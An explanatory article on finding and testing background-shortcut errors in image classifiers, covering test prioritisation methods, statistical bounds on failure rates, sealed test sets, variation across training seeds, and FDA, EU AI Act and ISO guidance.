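Someone who labels the 100 pictures with the highest scores will find 25 errors, none of them on asphalt. The ten shortcut errors are ranked last, behind 990 other pictures. A random sample of 100 would have about a 65% chance of including at least one. Sorting the pictures by background and labelling a few from each type would reveal the problem almost immediately.

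*Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in methods that choose training pictures. A model that has learned to link land with landbirds may be confidently wrong about waterbirds on land, so a method that requests labels for uncertain pictures will tend to skip the examples that could correct the model.

One way to choose which images to label is to average the model's uncertainty over each source of images, such as a camera or hospital, and request labels from the most uncertain source. In a test on tissue images from five hospitals, the best version of this method needed an average of 66 labels to reach 90% accuracy at the hospital where the model did worst. Choosing the most uncertain individual images took 370 labels, and taking equal numbers from every hospital took 464. In experiments with coloured digits, the advantage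 shrank when each source contained a mixture of typical and unusual images.

The experiments measured how well a model learned from the chosen labels, but finding errors for a test involves a similar search. Averaging uncertainty by source can help when the model is at least somewhat less certain, on average, about images from the unusual source. It would not help in the cattle example, where a camera that recorded only the asphalt pictures would have the lowest average uncertainty.

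### Selecting pictures by novelty, coverage or disagreement

Other methods choose pictures using the network's internal activity, not only the model's confidence. Coverage methods favour pictures that activate many of the network's neurons, or neurons that earlier test pictures didn't activate. The idea comes from software testing, where tests should run as much of the code as possible. Novelty methods, often called surprise methods, measure how far a picture's internal features are from those of the training pictures.

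*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 22 existing methods with a new one, DuFP, which combines two scores. The ambiguity score is high when the picture's features fit another class almost as well as the predicted one. The atypicality score is high when few training pictures of the predicted class have similar features. DuFP can therefore select a confident prediction if the picture looks unusual for its predicted class.

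The table gives the average percentage of fault detection for four image collections. This score is higher when errors come earlier in the queue, and a random order scores about 50. The adversarial sets mix ordinary images with ones that an attack altered to cause errors.

| Method | Ordinary pictures, all four collections | Adversarial sets, three collections | Adversarial set, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
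| DeepGini | 77–89 | 50–52 | 84 |
| Coverage: most neurons activated | 32–68 | 55–69 | 67 |
| Coverage: most new neurons activated | 50–51 | 50 | 50 |
| Novelty, one of six versions | 53–57 | 51–52 | 56 |
| DuFP | 79–91 | 56–67 | 85 |

DeepGini works well on ordinary errors, but on three of the four adversarial sets it was no better than a random order. This is probably because attacks can make a model confidently wrong, with predictions far from the 50/50 point. Counting activated neurons did better than DeepGini on those three sets, but on one collection of ordinary pictures it scored only 32, much worse than a random order. DuFP did better than DeepGini throughout, though only slightly on ordinary pictures.

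The poor result for novelty may be partly due to how Li and colleagues used it. They turned the novelty scores into a coverage measure, which favours a wide range of scores, instead of putting the most novel pictures first. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for one novelty method, which measures distances between features. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this method scored 0.943 with a ResNet-18 and DeepGini scored 0.942, where 1 is a perfect order.

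Liu and colleagues also tested their own method, which uses copies of the network saved during training. It favours pictures where the copies disagree with the final network and the final network's two highest probabilities are close. It scored 0.952 on the same pictures. The difference from DeepGini was larger on adversarial versions, where the method scored 0.926 and DeepGini scored 0.836.

Neither study varied the background separately from the object, so we don't know which method would best find background errors. Each may have trouble. If a network's features mostly represent the background, a cow on asphalt may look like an ordinary empty road and get a low novelty score. If the network learned to rely on the background early in training and kept doing so, the saved copies will all make the same mistake. The new methods may still help when the features also contain good evidence about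 the object, as Kirichenko and colleagues found they did on Waterbirds.

For now, the safer plan is to split the labelling budget between a random sample from each important background and pictures that an automatic method selects within each background. The random sample is also needed to estimate error rates, because the selected pictures would distort them.

### How many pictures are enough

Passing a test on 20 pictures is weak evidence that a model is reliable. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

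(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. The table gives the exact bounds.

| Cases with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the developer requires a failure rate below 1% for cows on asphalt, 300 photographs are enough only if the model recognises the cow in every one. With one failure, the test needs about 475 photographs to support the same claim, and with two failures about 630. The developer has to choose the number of photographs in advance, because adding more after each failure until the result looks good enough invalidates the bound.

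These numbers apply to each combination separately. If a model makes no errors on a test of 300 cows, but only 30 of them are on asphalt, the test shows only that the failure rate on asphalt is below 10%. If the developer makes ten such claims and wants 95% confidence that all of them are true, a simple correction replaces the 3 with 5.3. Each combination then needs about 530 cases without a failure to support a bound of 1%.

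A small test can also reject a good model. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted maximum. Its chance of making no errors in 300 cases is 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 22%, so it will probably fail. It would pass a test with 630 cases and two permitted failures about 39% of the time. Developers who expect their model to be only slightly better than the requirement therefore need a much larger test.

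The formula also assumes independent cases, and 300 frames from ten cameras are not independent. A common correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of frames per camera and ρ is the correlation between results from the same camera. With 30 frames per camera and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 frames are worth about

300 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 77

independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to almost 4%. If a background causes the model to fail at some sites and never at others, only the number of sites matters. Ten randomly chosen sites without a failure leave an upper bound of 26% on the share of sites where the model fails. Photographs from more places are then far more useful than extra frames from the same cameras.

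### Thresholds and sealed test sets

Before the test, the developer should write down the measure, the number of cases, the number of permitted failures and what will happen if the model fails. Otherwise the developer can easily excuse a bad result afterwards, for example by deciding that three missed cows were too blurred to count. Excluding blurred pictures is reasonable if the developer does it before anyone knows the model's answers.

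Repeated attempts weaken a test too. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a test that allows no failures in 300 cases. If a team trains ten such models and tests each on a new sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The team might then release that model, although it is no better than the other nine.

A sealed test set makes this harder. Somebody outside the development team keeps the pictures and labels, runs the model and reports only whether it passed. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, recommends keeping test data separate from the developers and the development process. Even a sealed set becomes less reliable with repeated use, because the team learns something from each result about which changes help. The person who keeps the set should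 record every use and replace the pictures after a number of attempts the team has agreed in advance.

If the model fails, the developer may train it on the kind of picture that caused the failure. Suppose the developer adds thousands of composites of cows on asphalt. A new set of similar composites is then an in-distribution test, even if it contains none of the same cows or roads. A high score would no longer show that the model recognises cows on backgrounds it hasn't trained on. The model might have learned to use the pasted edges, or to link asphalt with cows because most of the new asphalt pictures contain cows.

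The next test therefore has to be of a different kind. The developer could use real photographs instead of composites, empty asphalt to check for false alarms, and a background that never appears in training, such as a wooden bridge. It helps to choose that background at the start of the project and keep it out of all training data, because it is hard to find one the model hasn't seen later on.

### Testing each trained version

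A pass applies only to the version of the model that was tested. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes training 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with the same data and settings, except for the random seed, which determines such things as the starting parameters. The table gives the networks' average accuracy and how much accuracy varied between them.

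| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Strongly pixelated ImageNet | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures, but the standard deviation of their accuracy was 24 times as large on pixelated ones. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 networks would typically be about 11 points apart on pixelated pictures. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was only weakly related to accuracy on pixelated ones, so the ordinary test couldn't be used to choose a network.

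The differences on ObjectNet, which is more relevant to backgrounds, were small on average. But two networks gave different labels to 51% of its pictures, compared with 25% of ImageNet pictures from the same classes. The networks were right on only about a quarter of ObjectNet, so many of these disagreements must have been between two wrong answers, but one network's failures are still a poor guide to another's.

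The researchers found a similar effect in a system that detects diabetic eye disease. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random start of the final training stage and tested them on images from a type of camera not used in training. Their scores varied more on these images than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images from the new camera type doesn't fully explain the difference. Two versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed clearly on the new type.

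Developers therefore need to repeat the important tests after every new training run, even if they haven't changed the data or the design. They also need to repeat them after changing the confidence threshold or compressing the model. If another company owns the model and runs it on its own computers, the developer should record the model's version and test again when it changes. Using a small, fixed set of the most important combinations makes this retesting practical. Developers should reserve the sealed set for versions they intend to release.

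### What regulators and standards ask for

The FDA's draft medical-device guidance warns that a model can learn features of a particular scanner or clinical site. Its example is a set of melanoma images in which all the diseased cases include a ruler. The ruler is outside the object region, so a model that uses it depends on the background. The draft adds that such a correlation is especially hard to find if the validation data contain it too, as in an ordinary in-distribution test.

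The FDA draft says that test data should generally come from sites the developer didn't use to build the model. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, and recommends reporting results separately for relevant groups of patients and conditions. Success at three sites can't rule out failures elsewhere. If a model works at three randomly chosen hospitals, the 95% upper bound on the share of hospitals where it would fail is still 63%. The recommendations are not binding, and the FDA still listed the document as a draft in July 2026.

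In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which may include vision-language models. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a developer would first run benchmarks and then confirm the results under real or clinically representative conditions, for example by running the device without letting its output affect care. This resembles a quick screening test followed by tests on new photographs, but the discussion paper isn't guidance and creates no requirements.

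The EU AI Act sets broader duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probability thresholds they have defined beforehand. Article 10 requires data that take account of the geographical and contextual setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness. These duties can cover a model that works only against the backgrounds in its training images, but they are general and lack the kind of concrete example the US draft gives. A provider could use group tests and location splits as evidence of compliance.

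Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amendment moved the starting date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act leaves road vehicles mostly to separate approval rules.

Carmakers also use ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design can't cope with the situation. It would cover a car that fails to brake for a cow because the road is covered in snow, if the camera and brakes were working normally. Developers who follow it identify conditions that can trigger dangerous behaviour and look for dangerous scenarios they don't yet know about. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives further guidance on AI in road vehicles, including training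 and test data. To apply either document to backgrounds, a developer would list unusual combinations of object and scene as possible triggering conditions and test them like any other hazard.
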